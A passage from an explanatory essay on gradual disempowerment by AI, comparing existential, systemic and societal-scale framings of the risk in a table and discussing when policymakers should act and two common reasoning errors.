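|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Make sure people can still take work and decisions back from AI | Research on whether the loss would be severe and permanent | Terrible losses that people could later reverse |
| Existential risk factor | Keep people in charge of armies and power grids | Research on how disempowerment affects the chance of war or takeover | A powerless population that never suffers a further disaster |
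| Systemic risk | Run stress tests on ministries, banks and other essential services | Research on how one failure leads to others | Institutions that run smoothly but no longer serve people |
| Societal-scale risk | Track jobs and incomes, and compensate people who lose out | Work on whichever problem harms the most people now | Whether the loss would be permanent |

Some policies make sense under all four labels, such as two that Kulveit and colleagues suggest: requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue progressively. The label matters more for deciding when to act. A regulator who sees a societal-scale problem might reasonably wait until people lose income and then compensate them, but that would be too late if the same people were also about to lose their influence for good.

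Uncertainty also affects what to do first. 80,000 Hours guesses that research is the best way to help for now, and expects people in AI policy to become more important once researchers better understand the problem and its possible solutions. It describes gradual disempowerment as "potentially constituting an existential catastrophe", and the word "potentially" is worth keeping. Naming the outcome also helps, because "nearly everyone might permanently lose their say in government" is much harder to misunderstand than "existential risk".

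### Two mistakes to watch for

One mistake is to call every competitive loss existential. People who do this usually say who would lose but not how the loss would affect everyone else. A president might say that falling behind in AI is an existential threat and order the army to hand more decisions to machines. The president may be right about the danger to the country, but if other governments reason the same way, each adds to the competitive pressure that could cause people everywhere to lose their influence.

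The opposite mistake is to dismiss a process because it has no single moment of disaster. People who do this ask for the date of the catastrophe or a culprit, and they judge each decision separately. They may also be reassured when nobody reports an incident. From 2027, California officials must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents they have reviewed. Ten years without an incident would be very good news about AI-assisted weapons and rogue AI, but no evidence that voters could still change how the government sets their pensions.
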